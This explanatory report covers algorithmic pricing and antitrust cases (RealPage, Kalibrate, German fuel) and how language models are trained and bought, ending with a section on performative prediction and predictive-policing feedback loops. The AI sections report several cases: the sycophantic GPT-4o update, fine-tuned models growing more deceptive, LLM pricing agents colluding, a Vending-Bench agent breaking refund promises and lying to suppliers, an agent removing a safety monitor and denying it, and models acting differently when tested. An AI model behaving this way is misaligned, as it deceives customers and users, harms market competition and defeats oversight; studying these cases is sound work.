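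Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 80 or 120, and every seller subscribes. Adjusting prices to local demand is then worth 100 to each seller. If the vendor also raised the average price from 33.3 to 50, a seller who left could charge 37.5 and earn an average of 2,812.5, which is 312.5 more than it would earn by charging 50 like everyone else. Because 312.5 is more than 100, the seller would be better off without the software even if it were free. The vendor can charge the highest fee by keeping the average price at 33.3, which is what it would be if the sellers had designed their own algorithms.

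The shared algorithm does make prices respond more strongly to demand. This table applies the model's formulas to the landlord example, assuming every seller subscribes and cares a great deal about future profits.

| Demand (*a*) | Sellers design their own algorithms | Vendor maximizes its fees | Sellers maximize joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 |
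| 120 | 40 | 43.3 | 60 |

The vendor's prices rise and fall with demand as steeply as the prices that maximize joint profit, but their average is the lower, competitive one. A subscriber would like to undercut the others when demand is strong. In the model, the vendor prevents this by threatening to stop serving anyone who ignores its recommendations.

A vendor that had agreed with the sellers to maximize their profits would behave differently. Harrington and Ortner cite other theoretical work in which such a vendor adds a markup that grows as demand becomes more variable. Their own result also depends on sellers knowing what they would earn without the software. A landlord who only compared profits before and after subscribing would see them rise from 2,222 to 2,500 at the joint price and might credit the software. The vendor could then sell the markup as a benefit. Harrington and Ortner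 disclose that Harrington had worked for a defendant in a lawsuit over such software, though nobody connected with it funded the study.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in about 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) identifies likely adopters by abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as a station suddenly changing its prices more often, because the researchers did not know which stations had bought the software. A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, which would make the software's effect hard to separate from the market's. To reduce that problem, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which of its stations would adopt.

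Margins rose after adoption only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. A 2020 draft put that increase at 28% and found that it took about a year to appear. If the software had raised margins mainly by estimating demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

The delay suggests that the algorithms may have gradually learned not to undercut each other, which could also happen when language models set prices. Rival algorithms could learn this even if they came from different vendors. The study by Assad and colleagues is strong evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition, but it does not show that sharing a vendor was the cause, because they could not see the software or find out who had supplied it.

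### Rents in American cities

Rent-setting software could raise rents by coordinating landlords or by helping each one respond faster to rising demand. To separate the two effects, Calder-Wang and Kim used archived conference websites, press releases and company announcements to identify which management companies had adopted the software and when. They combined these adoption records with yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The 2019 data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million units.

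A recession helps tell the effects apart, because landlords who respond faster will cut rents sooner, while coordinating landlords will keep them high. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings that used the software had lower rents and fewer empty units than similar buildings in the same area without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty units. This is good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand, which benefited tenants during the recession.

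The researchers also found that in neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same software, those landlords charged higher rents and let fewer of their units. Faster responses alone would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. However, the pattern could also appear if landlords in those neighbourhoods faced similar cost increases.

For a more direct test, Calder-Wang and Kim modeled how renters in ten cities chose their homes. Rents were more consistent with users of the same software maximizing their joint profit than with each landlord maximizing its own. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different products. They estimate that joint pricing raised rents by an average of $25 a month in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year for 4.2 million units, although $25 a month on that many units comes to about $1.26 billion.

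Calder-Wang and Kim's test compares two models of behaviour and depends on assumptions about landlords' costs. They had no access to the algorithms and say they can't explain how any coordination arose or judge whether it was legal. Their data end before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020.

The test also favoured joint pricing among users of Lease Rent Option (LRO), a rival product that RealPage bought in December 2017. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of how the software coordinates rents, because LRO, as the Justice Department has acknowledged, needed less private data from competitors than YieldStar did. Coordination may not require much private data, in which case restricting the data will not be enough to stop it. Or the test may be picking up something else that users of pricing software have in common.

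Other estimates vary widely. The Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of coordination at an average of $70 a month per unit in buildings that used the algorithms, and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The council explained in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that it did not estimate the algorithms' overall effect on rents, which could include benefits from faster responses.

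Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offer a reason to expect a smaller effect, as PYMNTS explains. When most flats are occupied, a building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so competition is already weak and landlords gain less by ending it. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), addresses another complication, which is that sharing information can change rents even if every landlord maximizes only its own profit.

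### The case against RealPage

In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage under federal antitrust law, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants. The states say landlords had to give RealPage private information to use the software, including the rents they charged, their discounts and which units would soon be available. Nguyen (2026) writes for Oregon's Justice Department in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move* that RealPage allegedly pooled this information to recommend rents and pushed managers to accept the recommendations automatically.

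The government also objected to features that made rents easier to raise than to cut. The "governor guardrail", one of the features covered by the settlement, limits how far a recommendation can move in a day. If such a limit allowed a rise of 4% but a cut of only 1%, it would take about four days to undo one day's rise. The "sold-out guardrail", also covered by the settlement, raises the recommended rent once a building reaches its target occupancy. The software could also set a floor based on rents at other properties.

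Prosecutors cited a landlord who told RealPage that it had begun raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. This increase is weak evidence of coordination without a comparison with similar buildings that did not use the software.

RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects", ProPublica reported. The company says its software gives much more weight to a property's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. The evidence from the recession supports the claim about lower rents in a weak market, but it does not rule out coordination, because software can respond quickly to demand and still set rents that maximize joint profit.

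### What the federal judgment changed

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The states were not part of the settlement, despite that headline, and WSOC-TV confirmed with North Carolina's attorney general that the state's case was continuing. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It said the settlement formalized changes it had already made or planned.

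The judgment sets different rules for training a model and for running it. When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use private data from buildings with other owners. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It may use other owners' rents only to train the model that predicts renewals after a landlord has approved an offer. No model may identify geographic effects below the state level.

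As an exception, if a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may supply the missing data with private data from another owner's building. The other building must be outside the metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use its data for several competing owners in the same area.

The judgment also changes the software's settings:

- Landlords must choose their own limits before they can use automatic acceptance.
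- Limits on daily changes must allow equal percentage increases and decreases.
- Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the price floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling.
- RealPage may not make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation, reward them for accepting one, or reward its own staff for persuading them.
- The software may not reduce a building's target number of leases, except by rounding.

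The rule on leases comes closest to addressing the objective. In the landlord example, joint pricing led each landlord to let 50 units instead of 66.7. But none of the judgment's prohibitions specifies whose profit the software should maximize. The restrictions on data should make it harder for RealPage to align rents with nearby competitors' current rents. They can't guarantee independent pricing, because the software can use the same demand estimates to maximize either each landlord's own profit or the landlords' joint profit.

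A monitor with a three-year term can inspect the code and see how RealPage trains its models, so the government could find out what the models maximize. But the monitor's reports are confidential, except for disclosures in legal proceedings or as required by law, so tenants and landlords may never find out.

### What landlords must check

The government also holds buyers responsible. In its statement on a proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, the Department of Justice argued that using RealPage's products was likely to align landlords' prices and that the landlords understood this. By that argument, a landlord can't avoid responsibility by saying that the vendor designed the algorithm.

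Under the settlement in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (July 2026), Willow Bridge would have to meet two conditions before using pricing software from a company other than RealPage or its resellers. It would need the vendor to certify that the product meets the settlement's rules or those in the RealPage judgment, and it would have to notify the department 30 days in advance. It could not use a product that required it to accept recommendations. Other landlords could ask for a similar certificate in their contracts. They could also ask for a statement of whose profit the software maximizes, since the certificate might not cover that.

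### Renters' settlements and state lawsuits

In separate cases, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October 2026, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements total $359,925,000, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide whether they had broken the law.

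Nine states are still suing RealPage: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Tennessee. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reported on 2 October that the court had refused to dismiss the case. The states can now try to prove their claims, which the ruling did not decide. They have also settled with two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, for $7 million each.

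The District of Columbia is suing separately, and two landlords agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle, Brown (2026) reported in *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*. The judge later cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Kentucky is also suing separately and has settled with Greystar.

### New York's ban

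New York became the first state to ban landlords from using pricing algorithms to set residential rents. Its governor signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect on 15 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). Cities including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had already moved to restrict such software.

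RealPage challenged the New York law on free-speech grounds, arguing that its software gives landlords advice. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the law, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed, as Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reported. The state has asked the court to reconsider. If RealPage eventually wins, states may have trouble banning recommendations. They could still prosecute agreements to fix prices, because using software to carry out an illegal agreement doesn't make it lawful.

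### Kalibrate and California's law

California took a narrower approach than New York, but its law applies to all industries. Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also bans pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. Competitors that use the same pricing vendor are therefore not breaking the law by that fact alone.

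One of the first lawsuits under the new law concerns Kalibrate, which sells pricing software to petrol stations. Drivers filed the proposed class action in June 2026 against companies including Marathon and Circle K. They allege that station owners used the software to raise petrol prices by as much as 22 cents a gallon and diesel by 33 cents (Insurance Journal, 2026). These figures have not yet been tested at trial.

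The complaint, *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, says stations gave Kalibrate sensitive data on their costs and sales, and that the software connects directly to their pumps and signs. Overrides offer less protection in petrol retail than in housing. Harrington and Ortner point out that a landlord usually has time to consider a recommended rent, while petrol prices often change during the day and stations may need to automate them. A station manager who wants to keep control would have to set limits in advance and check regularly whether the software cuts prices as readily as it raises them.

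## Language models and agents bought as a service

A buyer of rent-setting software can at least ask whose profit it maximizes. It is harder to say what a language model is optimized for, because it is trained on several objectives before an organization buys access to it, and none of them is the organization's own purpose. Organizations also buy access to agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can take actions such as sending emails or placing orders.

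### Learning to predict text

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each piece of text from what comes before it. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. For a text with tokens *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, the training minimizes

−Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty for one token is zero if the model gave it a 100% chance, 0.69 if it gave it a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. This is the logarithmic loss again, applied to many possible tokens instead of two outcomes. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. For example, if most writers who mention a medicine give the wrong dose, training pushes the model to predict that wrong dose.

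A model trained only in this way continues text but often doesn't answer questions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, other software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

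### A score minus a penalty

Some of the scores come from a reward model. In the usual method, a human rater sees two answers, *A* and *B*, to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and its training fits the scores to the raters' choices with the formula

chance that a rater prefers *A* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

The reward model's scores predict which of two answers a rater will pick. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance, and if one answer leads by one point, it has a 73% chance. A rater who doesn't know the subject may pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, and the reward model will learn to score such answers higher.

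The developer then trains the language model to maximize the average value of

*r(x, y)* − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the request and *y* is an answer. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(*y* | *x*), and the starting model gives it with probability π₀(*y* | *x*). The first term rewards answers that the reward model scores highly. The second penalizes drift from the starting model, with strength β. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those its raters saw. Without it, training may find strange answers that score well without being good answers.

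If training could maximize this expression perfectly, the result would be

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r(x, y)*/β)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. An invented case with only two possible answers shows what β does. The starting model gives a candid answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20%, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher.

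| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

A stronger penalty slows the model's drift towards flattery, but it would slow an equally large improvement just as much. Changing the direction of the drift requires a better reward. Developers vary this method and add other rewards, such as one for computer programs that run correctly. A buyer receives the model that all these stages produce, usually without seeing the rewards, their weights or the value of β.

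### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had changed the rewards used to train the model. According to its unusually detailed account, the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

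OpenAI's rewards covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules, and popular with users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

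Adding a reward can have this effect even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering answer overtakes the candid one when *w* exceeds 0.5. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own.

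Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard behaviour tests, which generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the test results and the users' response were favourable.

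The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. In the arrest example, too, the distortion was in both the training data and the test data. The testers' unease was the only warning from a different source.

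By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and it said this mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Buyers can also write instructions, but OpenAI evidently did not think instructions alone were enough.

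### What changed afterwards

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over the chatbot's personality. In a second account a few days later, it said it would test for flattery before each release and could block a release over a model's behaviour, even if the user trial went well. It would also announce smaller updates. OpenAI hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so an organization using ChatGPT had no notice of the change.

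In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests based on its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), newer models follow the Spec better, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules. The tests cover the whole Spec, so the overall improvement isn't evidence that the models have stopped flattering users, or a measure of how much less they do it.

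Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues measured flattery more directly in a March 2026 study in *Science*. The 11 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers more highly. A developer that trains on such ratings will keep rewarding flattery unless something else in the objective counts against it.

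### Whose instructions come first

The cheapest way for a buyer to influence a rented model is to write instructions for it. How much those instructions can change depends on how the developer ranks instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks them in five levels, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Don't reproduce a protected book in full, even if a library's instructions allow it |
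| System | OpenAI, which can vary the rules by product or type of user | Extra safeguards for users under 18 |
| Developer | The organization that builds an application on the model | Give algebra students hints, not solutions |
| User | The person using the application | Solve this problem step by step |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context alone can change | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

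Text from a web page or another program has no authority over the model unless someone higher up grants it. OpenAI also sets some defaults at the developer and user levels, which only explicit instructions can change.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organized around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the limits, the application's builder gives directions within them, and users direct the work within both.

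A buyer's place in this ranking depends on what it bought. A shop that builds its own assistant on the model is at the developer level. If the shop buys a finished assistant from a vendor, the vendor is at the developer level, and the shop's staff may be only users. In that case, the vendor's instructions override the staff's, and the staff may never see what the vendor wrote.

The ranking also lets a buyer give the model a commercial aim that the buyer's customers can't remove. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products, which it does even when a customer asks for a competitor's. The 2025 Spec forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other language model companies, and in March 2026 OpenAI repeated its intention to optimize answers for users' benefit, not revenue. Those promises concern the model company's interests,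 not the shop's. OpenAI gives application builders wide latitude and expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. That is reasonable for recipe apps, but a tenant can't easily switch from a landlord's assistant to another.

Two of the new provisions are relevant to flattery. The model may take a particular side if a user or developer explicitly asks it to, but it shouldn't guess that this is what people want to hear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences the model infers from past conversations can't override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. A company that asks for blunt criticism of its drafts should therefore get it, even if an employee has always seemed to enjoy praise.

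These are descriptions of intended behaviour, and OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of them, including that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed, a week before the new version came out, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases.

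A buyer also can't fully learn from the Spec what the model is optimized for. OpenAI uses it to guide training and judge the results, but calls it "an interface, not an implementation". It describes how the model should behave, which in April 2025 included not flattering people, but it doesn't list the rewards or their weights.

### Training the model further

Some developers also let customers train a model further. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as the first stage of training, but on a small set of requests and answers that the customer supplies. An insurer might fine-tune a model on 5,000 letters written by its best staff, and the model would learn to imitate their tone, format and any mistakes they often make.

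A buyer's choice of examples can change the objective even though the formula stays the same. If the insurer keeps only the letters that customers didn't complain about, it trains the model to write letters that avoid complaints. Some of those letters may have been clear and fair, while others may have hidden the customer's right to appeal.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the buyer changes the model's objective explicitly by supplying a grader, a program or another model that scores answers. The service then trains the model to score higher. A hospital that wants help with billing codes could use a grader that gives one point whenever the model's code matches an expert's. If the grader instead scored each code by how much the insurer paid, the model would learn to choose codes that exaggerate how ill patients were.

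OpenAI introduced this service for its o4-mini model in 2025. Developers offer fine-tuning for only some of their models and can withdraw it, so a buyer should check what is available before planning around it. A buyer with enough skill and computing power can also train a model whose weights are public, which nobody can withdraw.

| Method | What the buyer changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
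| Instructions | The text the model receives before each task | The model itself and everything it learned in training |
| Fine-tuning on examples | The answers the model tends to imitate | Most of what it learned earlier, including habits that the examples don't touch |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | The score that further training maximizes | The starting model, the developer's rules for using the service, and anything the grader doesn't measure |

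Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on tasks unlike the buyer's examples. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites experiments in which models fine-tuned on narrow sets of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in other areas too. After fine-tuning, a buyer should therefore repeat its general tests as well as test the task it trained the model for.

### Training a model to win customers

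El and Zou also studied what happens when the objective is exactly what a business might ask for. They trained two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for customers, votes or attention. For the sales task, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, each of whom chose one of the pitches. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

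The other tasks used candidates' biographies with simulated voters, and news articles with simulated social media users. Each task had 1,024 items for training and a separate 1,024 for testing. Afterwards, a stronger language model checked whether each message misrepresented its source, and human reviewers validated the checks.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50% means no gain.

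| Task and model | Win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. The training also increased populist rhetoric in election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. Across both models and all five kinds of harm, the rate rose in nine of the ten cases. The researchers had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful, but this did not cancel the effect of the training.

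The results don't fully fit the idea that models trade honesty for success. Qwen became more deceptive in sales even though it gained almost nothing there, while Llama won more attention on social media and became less deceptive. Most messages remained accurate. The largest increase in deception, 189% for Qwen on social media, raised the share of deceptive posts from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs one model's 4.9% gain in votes with the other model's 22.3% rise in disinformation, which makes the tradeoff look more exact than it was.

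The design helps explain why deception succeeded. The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so they couldn't tell when a pitch was false. Inventing a waterproof case could only help a pitch. The objective counted the customer's choice but not what happened when the product arrived, just as the shirt company's formula left out working conditions.

A business that wants to train for sales can change this. It could reject any pitch that contradicts the product description before customers see it, which makes accuracy a constraint, or subtract points for returned goods, which makes accuracy part of the objective. Both remedies depend on detecting the false claim or its consequences, so training will still favour false claims that go undetected.

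### Agents told to maximize profit

An agent may behave in ways its owner never asked for, even without further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues had language models set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. Each agent could see past prices and its own results, and was instructed to maximize long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not suggest cooperating.

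The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually sells more, prices were lower but still above that level. In their written plans, the agents said they wanted to avoid price wars, and further tests indicated that this concern helped to keep prices high.

Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning that algorithms reach prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. Earlier experiments produced it with simpler learning algorithms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that those algorithms often needed long training and that competitors could sometimes exploit them. A language model is already trained and takes instructions in ordinary English, so a small shop could set up such an agent in an afternoon.

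Agents can collude by dividing a market rather than coordinating prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents sold several products and decided how much of each to supply. They divided the market so that each competed less with the others. A business that checked only whether its agent's prices matched a rival's could miss this.

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, with tasks including finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and answering complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had started with $500 and finished with an average of about $8,000, the best result up to then. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. The model promised a refund that it did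 not pay, and made false claims to suppliers while negotiating. In a version with several competing agents, it proposed that they all charge the same prices.

Several stronger models have come out since, so the score no longer shows what agents can earn. The behaviour is still informative because the instructions were so one-sided. "Whatever it takes" puts no weight on honesty, and a manager who said it to an employee would be relying on the employee to know that fraud was not allowed. A buyer could write "maximize profit, pay every refund you promise, and do not discuss prices with competitors". That would probably help, but El and Zou found that instructions to be truthful did not stop deception from rising when the training rewarded it.

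### How far simulations predict real behaviour

All these experiments used simulated markets. The best evidence that any of the results hold outside simulation comes from El and Zou, who showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training on text feedback and one written after. People chose the trained model's description as more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers.

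The simulated customers predicted people's preferences well, at least for this model and task. But the participants did not spend money, and the comparison did not test whether they would have noticed a false claim after the product arrived. Real shops also face returns, bad reviews, repeat customers and consumer law, which make deception more costly than it was in the simulation. This suggests that a business measuring profit over a year would see less deception than one measuring clicks. El and Zou are more pessimistic, because the public bears much of the harm and companies often pay for it only when a court finds them liable. That seems right for disinformation, because the misled reader is not a customer and cannot ask for a refund.

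Findings from simulated pricing agents may also not carry over to real markets. The simulated sellers repeatedly faced the same few rivals under stable conditions, which makes it easier to settle on high prices. In a real market, a new competitor might enter or a supplier might raise its costs. But margins at pairs of competing German petrol stations rose after both adopted pricing software, so the risk isn't confined to experiments. Nobody has yet shown how often language models lead to higher prices in practice.

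A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. A profit-seeking agent that treats a supplier as fictional might lie to it but deal honestly with a real one, or it might behave well only because the situation looks monitored. OpenAI's new Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even in an apparent simulation. If models followed that rule reliably, tests would be better evidence of how they behave in actual use.

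Simulations are therefore more useful for finding out what behavior an objective encourages than for estimating how often that behavior will occur. Before giving an agent real customers, a buyer can run it in a simulated market with the same instructions and grader it plans to use, and have someone read the messages as well as the profit figures. A short trial with real people may not be a better test. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o with real users failed to reveal the model's flattery because the company mainly measured whether they liked the answers.

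## Monitoring what the system does after deployment

Tests before launch can't fully show how people will respond once an organization acts on a system's output. Those responses enter the records that the vendor uses to train the next version and the buyer uses to judge the current one. A buyer that relies on these records alone can wrongly conclude that the system works or that it has failed.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

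Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, for example when a school helps a student who was predicted to drop out and the student stays.

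Suppose that 10% of one type of borrower default at the ordinary interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point to the real risk. A model trained on old records predicts 10%, so the lender charges more and 15% default. The retrained model predicts 15%, so the lender raises the rate again and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both approach 20%.

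At that point the model is performatively stable, which means that retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model back. If *D(θ)* stands for the data that result from using model *θ*, and *ℓ* for the loss, a stable model *θ*ₛ satisfies

*θ*ₛ = the *θ* that minimizes E[*ℓ(Z; θ)*] for data *Z* from *D(θ*ₛ*)*

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

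*θ*ₒ = the *θ* that minimizes E[*ℓ(Z; θ)*] for data *Z* from *D(θ)*

The stable model in the example is perfectly calibrated, and its average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A model that predicted no risk for any of these borrowers would keep them at the ordinary rate. Then 10% would default, and the average squared error would be 0.10. Retraining never produces this better model, because the lender's new records contain only borrowers who paid the higher rate.

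Even the optimal model is only the best at predicting outcomes. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model with the lowest error exaggerates the difference between two groups, because the exaggeration pushes their outcomes further apart and makes them easier to predict.

Repeated retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss has a suitable mathematical shape and outcomes do not respond too strongly to the predictions. In other cases, retraining can cycle. For example, a college might help every student whose predicted risk of leaving is above 35%, including a group whose risk is 50% without help and 30% with it. Once the college starts helping this group, a model trained on the new records predicts 30%, so the help stops. The group's risk returns to 50%, the next model flags them again, and the cycle repeats. *Outside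 the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can also settle on the model with the highest loss, when each model's loss is measured on the data that results from its use.

### Two districts and one set of records

Suppose two districts have the same true rate of offences, but police have recorded 60 in district A and 40 in district B. Each day, software sends the only patrol to the district with more records, where it finds one offence. The patrol records only what it sees. After 100 days, A has 160 recorded offences and B still has 40, so A's share of recorded offences has risen from 60% to 80%.

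Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme but does not correct the mistake. District A gets 60 of the next 100 patrols, and the totals rise from 60 and 40 to 120 and 80. The gap has doubled, and A's share is still 60%. The police now have twice as many records that seem to confirm that A has more crime.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed the proportional rule using an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the patrol goes, and if the patrol finds an offence, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When the true rates are equal, A's long-run share of the patrols settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, A's share usually ends up between 50% and 70%, and more data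 do not bring it closer to the correct 50%.

If the true rates differ even slightly, the rule eventually sends every patrol to one district. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a patrol that has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. But if each district started with 50 records, a rough calculation from their formula suggests that the 11% district would get 90% of the patrols only after more than a trillion records.

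The process is much faster when software discards old records, as many products do. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, removing 1% of the records each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, all the patrols were going to the area with more crime, although it had only 56.7% of the two areas' estimated offences. They also tested the prediction method of PredPol, a commercial product that uses past incidents to forecast where crime will occur. Its estimates varied widely between runs and did not settle on the true rates.

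Reports from residents reduce the error because they don't depend on where patrols go, but they remove it only if the software gives very little weight to offences that patrols discover.

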